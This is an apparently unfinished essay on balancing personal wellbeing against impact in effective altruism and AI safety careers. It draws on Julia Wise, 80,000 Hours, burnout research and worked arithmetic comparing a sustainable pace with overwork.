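# Sustainability and wellbeing in high-impact AI careers

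## Personal fit, burnout and Julia Wise's essay

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Its early members mostly discussed how much to give and to which charities. Many members now apply the same reasoning to choosing a career, and they disagree about how much their own wellbeing should count. Some argue that a career a person can sustain does more good than a nominally better one that ends in burnout. Critics reply that people can use this argument to avoid hard work, or to avoid working on the problem where they are most needed.

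Much of the career advice in the effective altruism movement comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the number of hours in a working life. 80,000 Hours (2026) considers itself part of the movement and focuses on risks from advanced AI, which it ranks well above every other problem. Most of the careers it promotes are therefore in AI safety, which covers technical, policy and supporting work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. These harms include AI systems that seek power, small groups that use AI to seize power, and biological weapons made with AI's help. By its count, only a few thousand people work on these risks.

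### "Cheerfully"

*Cheerfully*, an essay by Julia Wise dated 21 June 2013, is an early statement of the case for wellbeing. It describes a decision about having children and is not about AI or careers. When she was younger, Wise was struck by the thought that her choice to donate or not could determine whether someone else lived or died. She concluded that having children would be immoral because they would take too much time and money away from better causes. When her father said this did not sound like a life that would make her happy, she told him, "My happiness is not the point."

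A few years later, Wise was deeply bitter. She had always wanted and intended to be a parent, the decision not to have children was making her "sick and miserable", and the rest of her life looked more like an obligation than a joy. She and her husband, Jeff Kaufman, decided that the sacrifice was not worth a breakdown, and they set aside enough money for themselves to be able to raise a child. Reading her journal from before and after this change, Wise noticed that she had immediately become excited about the future again, although she was not yet expecting a child and did not know whether she ever would be.

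The Politic's *Sharing the Future*, a 2022 profile of the couple, also explains how their budget worked. Wise had been giving away everything she earned, while Kaufman's salary covered donations, household costs and savings. They looked up the cost of raising a child, and Kaufman set that sum aside from his own pay on the condition that Wise could not donate it, though they could have spent it on holidays. Wise therefore no longer had to weigh having a child against helping strangers with the same money, and she found that there was nothing she wanted to spend it on more than a child.

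The word "cheerfully" comes from George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, whose meetings Wise had attended for ten years. In a letter she dates to 1658, Fox urged his followers to set an example wherever they went, so that they would "walk cheerfully over the world, answering that of God in everyone". Quakers have tended to stress the second half of the phrase, which is an argument for human equality and against slavery. Wise preferred the word "cheerfully". Fox told people to be cheerful even though he had been jailed and beaten for his beliefs and had every reason to be bitter.

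From this Wise concluded that people should test their boundaries to find out which changes help others without too much sacrifice, but "when you find that something is making you bitter, stop". The limit differs from person to person. She wrote that others could give up parenthood without trouble, and she suspected that everyone has something that would be disproportionately painful to give up. Testing matters because people can't learn what they can give up cheerfully without trying, and without it the advice to stop could become an excuse for staying comfortable. The rule's weakness is that the bitterness comes late. Wise took a few years to discover that she had chosen wrongly, and a reader of the essay could take as long.

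At least one reader did not want the relief she offered. In a 2018 comment on the essay, the reader wrote that feeling in debt to the world was a burden but also a source of identity and strength, and that breaking down might be better than losing that feeling.

The essay appeared on Wise's blog, Giving Gladly. The philosopher Peter Singer, known for arguing that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do, recommended it in his post "Giving Cheerfully" to readers of The Life You Can Save, the organisation he founded. He described her change of mind as a more moderate course, and pointed out that the couple still gave almost half of their income to effective charities.

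Wise's story is evidence from only one person. She only suspected that being satisfied with her life made her more help to the world than she would have been as a "broken-down altruist". The couple's later donations fit her guess. According to The Politic, they gave $264,727 in one year and $400,000 in the next, by which time they had three children. But most of the family's income came from Kaufman's salary as a senior software engineer at Google, which few households could match, and no one can know how much Wise would have given if she hadn't had children.

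The essay is about money and parenthood. Wise later raised the same question about work, telling the profile's writer that in her early twenties she had tried to squeeze as much out of herself as she could without asking how she would sustain it over decades. Others have applied the idea to careers, including 80,000 Hours, which argues that people do more good in work they can keep up. The argument changes when it is applied to work, because bitterness doesn't reduce the number of malaria nets a donation buys, but it may lead a researcher to do worse research or leave.

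### Personal fit and the value of a career

80,000 Hours uses personal fit to compare careers. *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of its current career guide, defines personal fit as how well a person expects to perform compared with the typical person in the field, if they work at it. Because the definition assumes this effort, a beginner who would become very good with practice has high fit, whatever their current ability.

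The same chapter puts the whole of the guide's advice on choosing a job into one formula:

*Long-term career satisfaction = career capital + immediate impact + supportive conditions + personal fit*

The terms cover the following:

- career capital: skills, connections, credentials, character, and "runway", the savings that let a person go without pay for a while;
- immediate impact: how pressing the problem is, and how large a contribution the job makes to solving it;
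- supportive conditions: engaging work, supportive colleagues, met basic needs, and fit with the person's other goals in life;
- personal fit: estimated from what drives success in the field, the person's track record, and the views of experts.

The terms have no units and no weights, so the formula serves as a checklist for setting jobs side by side. Read as real arithmetic it would mislead, because in a sum a very important job scores well even for someone who would do it badly. 80,000 Hours therefore adds that impact itself depends on fit. An older article, 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, which it stopped updating in 2023, writes the relation as a product:

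*total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit*

Here fit means a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Fit therefore multiplies the good that the average holder of the post would do. Someone who gets through twice as much work of the same quality does roughly twice as much good, and someone with a fit of 0.1 does a tenth as much, however important the post. In the article's example, a person expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B, where the top 30% produce twice as much as the average. B is then the better choice unless A is more than twice as valuable on average. If A were ten times as valuable, the same person should take A, even if B were the more comfortable choice.

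In the guide, 80,000 Hours relies on a study of leaders in a range of fields to show how much people differ in output. The top tenth made about half of the contributions and the bottom half about 15%, and the most productive person was typically about 100 times as prolific as the least. Output is a rough measure of good done, and 80,000 Hours concedes that luck explains some of the spread.

Predicting fit is harder still. In the analysis of hiring tests that the guide reproduces, structured interviews did best, with a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance. That accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people, and only over the next couple of years. Fit may therefore matter a great deal even though people have little idea what theirs is, which is why 80,000 Hours tells readers to try a field on a small scale, through reading, conversations and a short project, before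 they commit to a degree in it.

Wellbeing enters this scheme in two places. The first is as a supportive condition, which is a separate term in the satisfaction formula. 80,000 Hours' *We reviewed over 60 studies about what makes for a dream job*, the guide's opening chapter, describes these conditions. Work engages people when they have freedom in how they do it, clear tasks, variety and feedback. Supportive colleagues help when someone is struggling, and they need not be friends. Long commutes, very long hours, pay that feels unfair, job insecurity and serious conflicts with the rest of life are all associated with dissatisfaction.

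80,000 Hours thinks an undemanding job is bad for people, and that the ideal job demands slightly more than a person can currently do. It also thinks the harm from stress depends on how long it lasts. A stressful project may be harmless for a week but quite harmful over two years, and people can handle long hours in a meaningful challenge that has an end. However, most of the research behind the chapter measures job satisfaction, and satisfied workers are not necessarily productive.

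Wellbeing also affects performance over time. According to the guide, people can push through school subjects they dislike and get good grades, but this is hard to sustain for 10 or 20 years. The older article defines fit by long-term productivity, so anything that slows a person down over the years or makes them quit lowers their fit and therefore their impact.

Someone who gives their own happiness no weight, as the young Wise did, can strike supportive conditions off the list, but they can't ignore any effect misery has on their work. If they would do excellent work for decades while unhappy, the second route gives them no reason to change anything.

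### Burnout, tiredness and depression

*Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (World Health Organization, 2019) gives the definition of burnout in ICD-11, the current edition of WHO's International Classification of Diseases. Burnout is a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed". Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional efficacy. WHO classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. Wise's essay does not describe burnout by this definition, because her misery came from a decision about children.

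The three dimensions go back to the psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, became the standard tool in the field. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) distinguishes burnout from exhaustion alone. It calls people who score high only on exhaustion "overextended" and reports that they experience their workplace quite differently from people who score high on all three dimensions. People who are cynical without being exhausted come closer to full burnout. A policy analyst who is worn out after a hard month but still believes in the work is overextended, and may be in less trouble than a colleague who sleeps well but has stopped caring whether the work succeeds.

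Researchers disagree about how distinct burnout is from depression. Maslach and Leiter argue that burnout is specific to work, while depression can affect every part of life, and that each can lead to the other. Bianchi and Schonfeld (2024), in *Beliefs about burnout*, reply that a condition can be both job-related and depressive, just as back pain from work is still back pain. They cite dozens of studies in which exhaustion, the core of burnout, correlates more strongly with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or inefficacy, which is odd if the three form a distinct syndrome.

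Baka, Prusik and Grala (2025), in *Burnout or Depression?*, surveyed 9,793 randomly selected Polish police officers and found that burnout and depression were closely related but statistically separable. Among the earlier meta-analyses they cite, one by Bianchi's group put the correlation between exhaustion and depression at 0.80, high enough to suggest a single condition, but several others found about 0.5. The distinction matters because a depressed person who calls the problem burnout may change jobs when they need treatment.

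Bianchi and Schonfeld give two more reasons why it is hard to plan a career around avoiding burnout. Researchers have no agreed criteria for diagnosing it, so nobody knows how common it is. In one American study of nearly 7,000 surgical residents, the share with burnout ranged from 3% to 91% depending on the definition. Burnout is also less strongly linked to working conditions than its definition implies. A meta-analysis of 48 studies that followed workers over time found that stressors such as workload had only small effects on burnout, and found better evidence that burnout leads people to report more stressors. All of those studies used self-reports, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. Still, someone who takes a less demanding job for their health cannot be sure that it will protect them.

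### How hard to work, and what to work on

Advice about wellbeing often fails to separate pace from direction. Pace is how many hours a person works, how intensely, and for how long without a break. Direction is which problem they work on, and in which role. These choices are independent, so a person can work on the most important problem in the world for forty hours a week.

Wise changed her mind about how much to give. She and Kaufman kept more of their money, but nothing in the essay suggests that they gave the rest to less effective charities. The essay is therefore a much better precedent for cutting one's hours than for moving to a less important problem because the work is more pleasant.

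80,000 Hours also separates choosing a problem from choosing a job. The *Summary* of its guide recommends looking first for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, then thinking broadly about ways to contribute to them, and then looking for the roles that fit the reader best. Supportive conditions are one of the factors for comparing job offers, alongside impact, career capital and fit. In this order, a person's comfort has little effect on which problem they choose and much more on which job they take.

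In practice the two choices are linked, since some roles come with a fixed pace. Burnout also has causes other than pace. Maslach and Leiter list six areas in which a person and a job can be mismatched: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. Only workload is directly about pace. An AI safety researcher who likes the work but is worn down by twelve-hour days can start by working less. If the cause is a controlling manager, shorter days won't fix it, and the remedy is to change teams. Someone who finds research itself tedious may do better in policy or operations, working on the same problem. The case is harder when someone has tried several such roles and is miserable in all of them, because only then is wellbeing a reason against working on the problem at all.

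## The case that a sustainable career does more good

People can argue for a sustainable pace of work without giving their own happiness any weight. The argument is therefore aimed at someone like the young Wise, who cared only about results. It has four premises:

- A person's impact adds up over a whole career, so the later years count as well as the early ones.
- Overwork makes burnout more likely.
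- Burnout costs more output than the extra hours gain.
- Visibly miserable people put others off doing the same work.

Benjamin Todd makes most of this case in *How to balance impact and doing what you love*, published by 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded. He argues that even someone whose only career goal is to make a difference should probably aim to contribute sustainably for 40 years. People are more likely to excel in the long term at work that they enjoy and that fits with their personal life. Todd also counts inspiring others among the biggest ways to have more impact, and thinks this is much easier for someone who enjoys their life.

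Todd admits that conflicts between impact and happiness "do arise". The higher-impact path may mean working harder than would be ideal for a person's happiness, or trying several paths that lead nowhere. He handles this by deciding in advance how to divide his money and time. Making a difference is the top goal of his career and he forgoes 10% of his income, but he uses the other 90%, and most of his time outside work, for whatever makes him happiest. He concedes that this may not be the best trade-off, but he doesn't have to reconsider it every day. Wise gained the same advantage when Kaufman set aside money for a child. Todd's rule covers his income and free time, but not how many hours he should work.

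### Toner's near-burnout

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, discussed working hours in *Sustainable motivation* (Toner, 2019), a talk at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. She described a period about a year and a half into her job at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, when she was helping the organisation grow, exploring AI policy, managing a few people and running side projects. She felt she was doing none of it well, and she responded by pushing herself harder. She cared about the work and loved her colleagues, but on some days she wanted to run away and live by the ocean.

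Eventually she told her manager, Holden Karnofsky. He thanked her and asked her to tell him first if it happened again. He pointed out that working evenings and weekends might give her 25% or 50% more time, at the risk of burning out, while talking to her colleagues and setting better priorities might make her five or ten times more effective.

These were a manager's rough figures, and someone who has already sorted out their priorities can still get more done by working longer. But Karnofsky's comparison is good advice on what an overloaded person should try first. Toner had kept working through her tasks when she should have been asking which ones to drop.

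Toner compares working on the edge of burnout to drunk driving, because it endangers other people as well. When someone burns out, colleagues have to take over what they drop, and the work may suffer. She therefore thinks it is a terrible strategy even for someone who would sacrifice everything for the cause. She replies to those who believe they could handle it that many people felt the same just before they burned out.

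Toner instead recommends sustainable motivation, a rhythm of work that a person could keep up indefinitely. This doesn't always mean shorter hours. A weekend off may not help someone on a stressful project, and someone on a good team may work long days without tiring. Her test is whether a person could keep living as they do now for the rest of their life. She thinks a sprint that fails this test can still be a great decision if the person chooses it knowingly, is convinced it is worth it, and tells the people they live and work with, who can help make sure it ends.

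### Aiming for the minimum

A person can accept all of this and still apply it badly. Tessa Alexanian had read Wise's essay and agreed that she couldn't be miserable all the time, but she then tried to get by on as little leisure as possible, as she recounts in *Aiming for the minimum of self-care is dangerous*. In 2018 she had an engineering job, coordinated volunteers for an EA Global conference and ran biosecurity events. She tracked her time in half-hour blocks and cancelled plans with friends unless they could work side by side. She was confident that she was spending too much time on herself until the middle of that year, when she had a breakdown and spent a month under her family's supervision.

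Alexanian gives two main reasons why this approach fails. First, the minimum keeps moving. Someone who cuts their sleep from eight hours to seven and feels fine has learned only that they need seven hours or less, so they have to cut again to find the minimum. Second, a person at the minimum has no slack to absorb a shock, such as a friend moving away, a relative dying or, in her case, a psychiatrist advising a change of medication. The warning signs are also less clear than with sleep, where a tired person eventually has to nap.

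Her point about slack matters for any 40-year plan. Someone who can only just keep up their pace in a normal year can't keep it up over a whole career, which will include several bad years.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. A steady worker produces 1 unit of good a year for *T* years. A hard worker produces 1 + *g* units a year until they burn out after *B* years, and *r* units a year from then on. Their totals are:

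*steady worker = T*

*hard worker = (1 + g)B + r(T − B)*

Hard work wins only if:

*gB > (1 − r)(T − B)*

The left side is the extra output from the hard years, and the right side is the output lost to burnout afterwards. Suppose *g* is 0.25, the lower of Karnofsky's two figures, burnout comes after 3 years and permanently halves output, and the career lasts 40 years. The hard worker produces 3.75 units before burning out and 18.5 after, for a total of 22.25, while the steady worker produces 40. The extra effort adds 0.75 units, and burnout reduces output by 18.5.

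The two workers break even when *T* = *B*(1 + *g*/(1 − *r*)), which is 4.5 years with these numbers. Someone who expects the work that matters to be over within four years would do better to work hard, so short AI timelines could change the conclusion.

Other assumptions also change it, as the following variations on the 40-year case show:

| Assumption about the hard worker | Hard worker's total | Steady worker's total |
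|---|---|---|
| Burns out after 3 years, output halves for good | 22.25 | 40 |
| Burns out after 20 years, output halves for good | 35 | 40 |
| Burns out after 3 years, output falls by 10% for good | 37.05 | 40 |
| Burns out after 3 years, works at half output for 2 years, then recovers fully | 39.75 | 40 |
| Never burns out | 50 | 40 |

Even mild damage can cancel the gain from working too hard if the damage is permanent. After only three hard years, a lasting loss of just over 2% is enough. If people recover within a couple of years, however, burning out once barely reduces their total output, though it may be a dreadful experience.

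The formula also assumes that hard work always ends in burnout. If burnout is only a risk, the hard worker's expected total is 50 minus 27.75 times the probability of burning out. Hard work is then expected to produce more than a steady pace whenever that probability is below about 36%, even if burnout halves output permanently. The example also leaves out skills. Extra hours early in a career may make a person better at their job for decades, which would favour the hard worker. The case for a steady pace therefore depends on how much people gain from longer hours, how likely they are to burn out, and whether they recover.

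### How much the extra hours add

The best data on hours and output come from British munitions factories in the First World War. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalyses records that government investigators collected, mostly in 1916. Its main data set has 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers at one large factory, covering about 140 women, 56 men and 15 teenage boys. Their working weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. The records measure output clearly because the factories paid most workers by the piece.

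Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. Without Sunday rest, they produced about 10% less, even when total hours stayed the same. Pencavel estimated that a six-day week of 48 hours produced slightly more than a seven-day week of 70.

These results support longer hours for some people. If they applied to a researcher, going from 40 hours to 49 would raise their output by about 22%, close to the 25% in the worked example. But going from 48 hours to 70 and giving up the day of rest would add nothing, even if the researcher never burned out.

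Pencavel concedes that such a small data set may look "almost anecdotal". Few of the observations lie beyond the peak, so he draws the more guarded conclusion that output is not very sensitive to hours above 60. He also notes that the data cover only people well enough to work, which may hide some of the harm from long weeks. In a later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), he used records on munitions workers to look at adjacent weeks, and argued that performance suffers after a long week that leaves too little time to recover. Neither paper follows anyone for long enough to show how overwork affects a career.

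It is hard to know how far any of this applies to research. A tired researcher may choose the wrong experiment and waste a month, a mistake that someone machining fuse parts could hardly make. But a researcher can switch to reading or email when they can no longer concentrate.

Lynette Bye, who coaches effective altruists, looked for better evidence in *How long can people usefully work* and called her post "the blog equivalent of a null finding". She found one relevant data set on mental work, covering 1,114 chief executives who worked 52 hours a week on average. Working 10% longer was associated with 3.3% higher company productivity, but the longer hours may not have caused the difference, since a thriving company may give its chief executive more to do.

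Bye guesses that the value of extra hours falls steeply at around 40 to 50 a week, and that total output starts to fall somewhere between 50 and 70. She stresses that this guess rests on only two data sets. She also traced the popular claim that people can manage only about four hours of intense concentration a day to small studies of monotonous tasks. She puts more trust in the reports of productive people, who commonly describe doing three to five hours of deep work a day on their top priority, plus several hours of lighter work.

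Someone who now works 40 hours a week would probably get more done by working moderately longer. The evidence for a 60-hour week is much weaker, and the case against it doesn't depend on burnout.

### How much burnout costs

*The link between burnout and job performance* (Corbeanu et al., 2023) combined 45 studies of people at work. Performance correlated at −0.17 with exhaustion, −0.16 with detachment from the work and −0.23 with a sense of inefficacy. Each of these accounts for only 3% to 5% of the variation in performance. The correlations were stronger in corporate roles (−0.21, −0.28 and −0.41), which are probably closer to research than most of the other jobs. The last figure is hard to interpret, because people who perform badly have good reason to feel ineffective.

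The results for academic work are similar. *Does burnout affect academic achievement?* (Madigan and Curran, 2020) pooled 29 studies with 109,396 students and found a correlation of −0.24 between burnout and achievement. None of these correlations shows whether burnout lowers performance or poor performance causes burnout. *The job performance and job burnout relationship* (2025), which used 3,339 observations of academics over three years, treated poor performance as the cause and found a small link.

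Halving output, as the worked example does, therefore looks far too pessimistic for the typical burned-out person still in their job. But studies of people at work are likely to miss those who have left, who lose the most output.

Swedish administrative records do include such people. *The economic burden of burnout* (Nekoei, Sigurdsson and Wehr, 2024) uses them to estimate that burnout reduces national labour income by 3.6% through sick leave, lost earnings and the effects on spouses and children. It also finds that people who burn out have substantial and permanent earnings losses, which is the most important result for the worked example. Earnings are an imperfect measure of output, and the records probably capture the more severe cases. Still, this is the best evidence that some people never fully recover, and over 40 years even a small permanent loss outweighs a few years of extra work.

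The premise that overwork causes burnout has less support, because the meta-analysis that Bianchi and Schonfeld cite found only small effects of workload and other stressors. Toner was overloaded, but what she needed was to talk to her manager and set priorities.

People in these careers report a lot of distress. In a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, described a survey of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Among respondents, 59% had some experience of burnout, 52% said psychological difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

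The 59% isn't comparable to the 36% at which hard work stops being worthwhile in the worked example, even though it is well above it. Respondents could mean anything by "burnout", from low motivation to being unable to function. The survey also had no comparison group, and people who still work in a field have not suffered the worst outcome. Some respondents may have burned out while working ordinary hours.

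Greenberg compares people in these careers to Olympic athletes, who rest because they want to win. He thinks alternating between frantic work and collapse is a bad strategy. In the worked example, someone who repeatedly works hard for three years and then spends two at half output produces 38 units over 40 years, 5% less than the steady worker.

Distress can also reduce output in people who never burn out. In 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), its former chief executive Howie Lempel says he probably loses hours of work to anxiety in a normal week. At one stage he couldn't work for the hour before each weekly meeting with his boss because he dreaded admitting that he hadn't done enough. Working longer hours would not have solved this, and might have made it worse by raising his expectations of himself.

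### The effect on other people

Todd claims that happy people inspire others, and this effect could matter more than anything in the worked example. Someone who persuades one equally able person to take up the same work for 40 years has doubled their impact, which no amount of overtime could do. Similarly, Toner doesn't think a community that expects people to give up their nights and weekends will last for decades, and she advises against glorifying people who are always busy. She sees productivity as only one of several reasons to work sustainably.

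Neither of them offers data on whether miserable colleagues put people off. They plausibly do, particularly when someone with a family is deciding whether to join a team that works every weekend. But visible sacrifice may also attract some people, because it shows that the team believes in its work.

### People who work long hours without burning out

Toner has a friend who could easily do 60 or more productive hours a week, but he tracks his time so that he stops at 55 and sees his wife. Bye knows several people who consistently do 8 to 12 hours of focused work a day. Most of them are chronically stressed about their work, but she can't tell whether the work causes the stress or stressed people work more to cope with it.

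The Swedish data suggest that such people are not just lucky. According to Nekoei and colleagues, stress-tolerant workers burn out no more often in high-stress occupations than in other occupations, and the extra cases in high-stress occupations are among people with low tolerance. Someone with high tolerance might therefore have a burnout risk well below 36%, and could do more good by working harder than most people should.

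Successful people who work long hours are a poor guide to how often people succeed that way, because those who tried the same thing and broke down are much less visible. In the comments on Alexanian's essay, one reader pointed to entrepreneurs and political campaigners who work extremely hard. Alexanian replied that campaigns and start-ups are races against time, in which an extra month of work matters more than usual. The same reader later decided that ordinary working hours were probably best for long-term impact, except when an important project has a deadline.

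Toner and Bye both suggest trying longer hours to find out how much one can tolerate, but a short trial may mislead people. In the Swedish data, stress symptoms build up over about a year before a person burns out, so someone who feels fine after three months of 60-hour weeks still knows little about whether they can sustain them.

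## The case that wellbeing conflicts with the most important problem

The argument for a sustainable pace relies on people to judge how much they can bear, but someone who wants shorter hours or a more enjoyable subject has a motive to decide that these also do the most good. Critics in the effective altruism movement suspect that this motive often sways people's judgment. Some also argue that a few problems matter so much more than the rest that a short, unhappy career spent on one of them could be worth more than a long, happy one elsewhere.

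### Burnout as an excuse

A much-discussed criticism of the burnout argument is a fictional conversation between two effective altruists. Alice gave up her dream of making games, gives away half her income and works on AI because she thinks it is the most important problem, although she cares more about global health emotionally. Bob is a well-paid software developer who gives away 10% and spends his weekends watching television. When Alice asks why he doesn't do more, Bob replies that he would burn out and do less good overall, so he is obliged not to.

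Alice finds it a remarkable coincidence that the amount of good Bob feels comfortable doing is also the most he can do. She thinks he could probably do more at a small extra risk. If burnout were really holding him back, she argues, he would have studied what causes it, how severe it gets and which precautions work. She asks whether he would work harder in a world where everything that protects her from burnout, including exercise, therapy and hard-working friends, protected him equally well, and where advice to rest did as much harm as advice to work harder. Bob admits he doesn't really want to work harder.

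Alice asks whether Bob would work harder if doing so wouldn't burn him out. He still wouldn't, so burnout can't have been his main reason. But this reveals only his motives, and Bob may be both reluctant to work harder and right that it would burn him out. The writer has explained that Alice doesn't speak for them, and that they wanted to raise questions more than to persuade readers that she is right.

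Alice also asks for more knowledge than anyone has. There are no agreed criteria for burnout, so Bob couldn't calculate his risk however diligent he was, or be confident that one extra evening a week would harm him. He could find out by trying it, as Wise recommends, provided he keeps the slack that Alexanian lacked.

Effective altruists call Bob's kind of coincidence suspicious convergence. Two qualities can be correlated without the same option ranking first on both. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest player in a league is seldom the best. People often do enjoyable work well, so enjoyment and impact are probably correlated. Even so, someone with dozens of possible jobs should be surprised if the most enjoyable one also had the most impact. Catherine Brewer weighs this argument in a draft essay, *two views on impact* (2026). People also care about prestige, location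 and their friends' opinions, and she asks what mechanism would align all these preferences with impact.

One warning sign is that a person finds new reasons to stay in the same job after becoming convinced that another problem matters more. They may still be right to stay. An enjoyable job may well do a lot of good, but the claim that someone's favourite job does the most good of any open to them needs a separate argument.

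Wellbeing and impact occasionally conflict. In *My bargain with the EA machine*, Neyman (2022) pictured his possible careers as an elliptical cloud of points, plotted by their impact and by how good they would be for him. The career that was best for him lay towards the high-impact side, partly because he enjoyed working with other effective altruists, but another career would have had more impact. He imagined the highest-impact career as exhausting work on AI alignment theory, just short of burnout. About a year later, he reported that he was about to start a job at ARC, an AI alignment research group. He said the work was among the most interesting in the world for someone with his interests, and that ARC was also about the most impactful place he could work, which he put down to luck.

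Even if Alice is right about Bob, pressing him may not help. Several readers of the conversation said her approach would make them want to do less, and one argued that guilt makes people who might have changed defend themselves instead. Another reader, half burned out in a policy job, credited the conversation with about a quarter of their productivity over the previous two months, but also described a cycle in which fear had driven them into burnout.

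In *Why Ten Percent?* (2023), the philosopher Amy Berg found little firm evidence on whether demanding a lot puts people off. She recounts Ben Sachs's argument that people would fall only slightly short of a demanding standard. His main evidence is an experiment in which people cheated on a test for small sums, but only a little. Berg replies that people who cheat for ten cents might ignore a costly lifelong demand altogether. Giving What We Can, which asks its members to pledge 10% of their income, found anecdotally that more people pledge when it presents giving as an opportunity than as an obligation.

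A more moderate reply to Alice is that people should be ready to work miserably when circumstances require it, but that this happens very rarely and only for a limited time. This is close to Toner's view of sprints. It gives Bob no excuse to refuse every extra effort, but it doesn't justify asking him to live like Alice permanently.

### How much more one problem can matter

Bob chose both his cause and his working hours based on what was comfortable. Thinking about AI frightens him, so he mostly donates to malaria prevention, although he suspects that AI matters more. If problems differ greatly in importance, his choice of cause could reduce his impact far more than taking weekends off.

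80,000 Hours claims in *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* that some of the careers open to a reader probably do over 100 times as much good as others. The differences get this large because the effects of problem, role and fit multiply. Someone who finds a problem where extra work achieves three times as much, and a role in which they contribute three times as much, does nine times as much good. A career ten times better on each of the three factors would be 1,000 times better overall.

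80,000 Hours concedes that such a career often doesn't exist, and that extreme estimates tend to shrink when examined more closely. It thinks people can often find a path 10 times better than their current plan, and sometimes one over 100 times better. It stopped updating that article in 2023, but *The world's biggest problems*, part of its current career guide, repeats the 100-fold figure for the choice of problem.

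The case for such large differences between problems rests on their size and on how neglected they are. In *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, 80,000 Hours assumes that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, which means that each extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on the problem. The 100th person therefore adds about 100 times as much as the 10,000th. Some problems also seem over 100 times bigger than others, which would make the total difference 10,000-fold, though 80,000 Hours thinks it may be wiser to act as if it were about 1,000-fold.

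It reaches the lower figure in two steps. Moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty might multiply a person's impact by 10 to 100, and moving from there to existential risk, such as human extinction, might do so again. These estimates are judgements, and they depend heavily on how much future generations count.

The steady worker and the hard worker in the worked example were working on the same problem. Suppose instead that the steady worker spends 40 comfortable years on a lesser problem and produces 40 units of good. The hard worker takes on a more important problem, burns out after 3 years and never works again, having produced 3.75 units. The short career still does more good if each of its units is worth more than 40 ÷ 3.75, or about 10.7 times as much. The threshold changes with the hard worker's fit and with what happens after burnout:

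| Hard worker on the important problem | Units produced | How many times more each unit must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves for good after 3 years | 3.75 | 10.7 |
| Leaves after 3 years, half as productive throughout | 1.875 | 21.3 |
| Leaves after 3 years, a tenth as productive throughout | 0.375 | 107 |
| Burns out after 3 years, then continues at half output | 22.25 | 1.8 |

If 80,000 Hours is right about a 100-fold difference, a career that ends in collapse could do more than nine times as much good as a comfortable one. This conclusion can hold even if the figure is doubtful. Someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other problem is worth 100 times as much, and otherwise thinks the two equal, should expect it to be worth 10.9 times as much, just above the threshold. Doubt undermines the conclusion only if the comparison might be just as wrong in the other direction, which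 is possible. Brewer notes that capable people who share the same values and have thought about these priorities for a long time still disagree.

The comparison leaves out a tolerable job on the important problem. A steady worker there produces 40 of the more valuable units, over ten times as many as the person who collapses, and the importance of the problem multiplies both totals equally. That importance is therefore a reason to switch to the problem, but not to work at a pace that leads to burnout. Even a supporting role that does a tenth as much good per year does more good in total than three hard years followed by nothing.

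A person who doesn't want to switch can still reply that the important problem doesn't suit them. In *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, Joris (2024) describes hearing this from newcomers at an effective altruism event. Many of them already cared about climate change or gender equality, had studied the subject and felt motivated. They concluded that their fit was excellent and that the work must be the most impactful thing they could do. Joris thought that many of them had overestimated their fit or underestimated how much causes differ, and that others wanted to help one cause but believed they wanted to do the most good. Joris advises people to identify high-impact careers first, then ask which would suit them.

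Fit is particularly easy to misuse because it is imprecise and each person can claim to know their own fit best. One commenter on the post pointed out that people can rate such a variable higher for the options they like and lower for the others.

But another commenter, Amber Dawn, told Joris that motivation is also part of fit. A young climate campaigner who feels no excitement about AI would have to compete for jobs with people who already have expertise and find it easy to work hard. A third commenter noted that the value of a cause differs from the value of adding one more person to it. A capable graduate at a leading organisation might do much the same work as whoever it would otherwise have hired, but the same graduate might transform a small charity working on gender equality.

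80,000 Hours has advised someone to stay with the problem it ranks lower. The person could take a senior post in international development policy or start at the bottom in emerging technology policy. They seemed able to contribute about 100 times as much in the senior post, which also suited them better, and 80,000 Hours recommended it. Emerging technology policy would have had to be more than about 100 times as pressing to outweigh that advantage.

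In *How to get good at something useful*, 80,000 Hours says it would never recommend a high-impact job that a person would be bad at. In its older article on fit, it says it would "almost never" encourage a career that someone dislikes, because they are unlikely to stick with it and would lose much of their impact. That reason is weaker than it looks, because by the table, someone who leaves after three good years on a problem 100 times as important still achieves more than they would in 40 years on the lesser one. The advice is sound if dislike makes people much less productive from the start, or if they could do something more bearable on the same problem.

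Dislike can do that. One effective altruist gave up a plan to work in finance and donate, and instead began a master's degree in computer science, hoping eventually to direct government research funding. They had always found programming painful, but they ignored warnings about fit because they thought they were tougher than the people warning them. They soon found they couldn't concentrate, stopped attending classes and dropped out, and were then unemployed for several years. They are reluctant to call it burnout, since they had never worked long hours. When they later took an ordinary office job, they were soon working 55 hours a week without difficulty. This is one person's account, and others learn to like work they began out of duty. But this person didn't get even the three productive years that the table assumes from the important career.

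The conflict between wellbeing and working on the most important problem therefore affects fewer people than the 100-fold figure suggests. It arises for someone who could do the work well, would be miserable in every role on the problem they could realistically get, and couldn't do as much good by taking another job and donating. Such people exist, and for them happiness and impact don't go together.

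### Happiness as a goal in its own right

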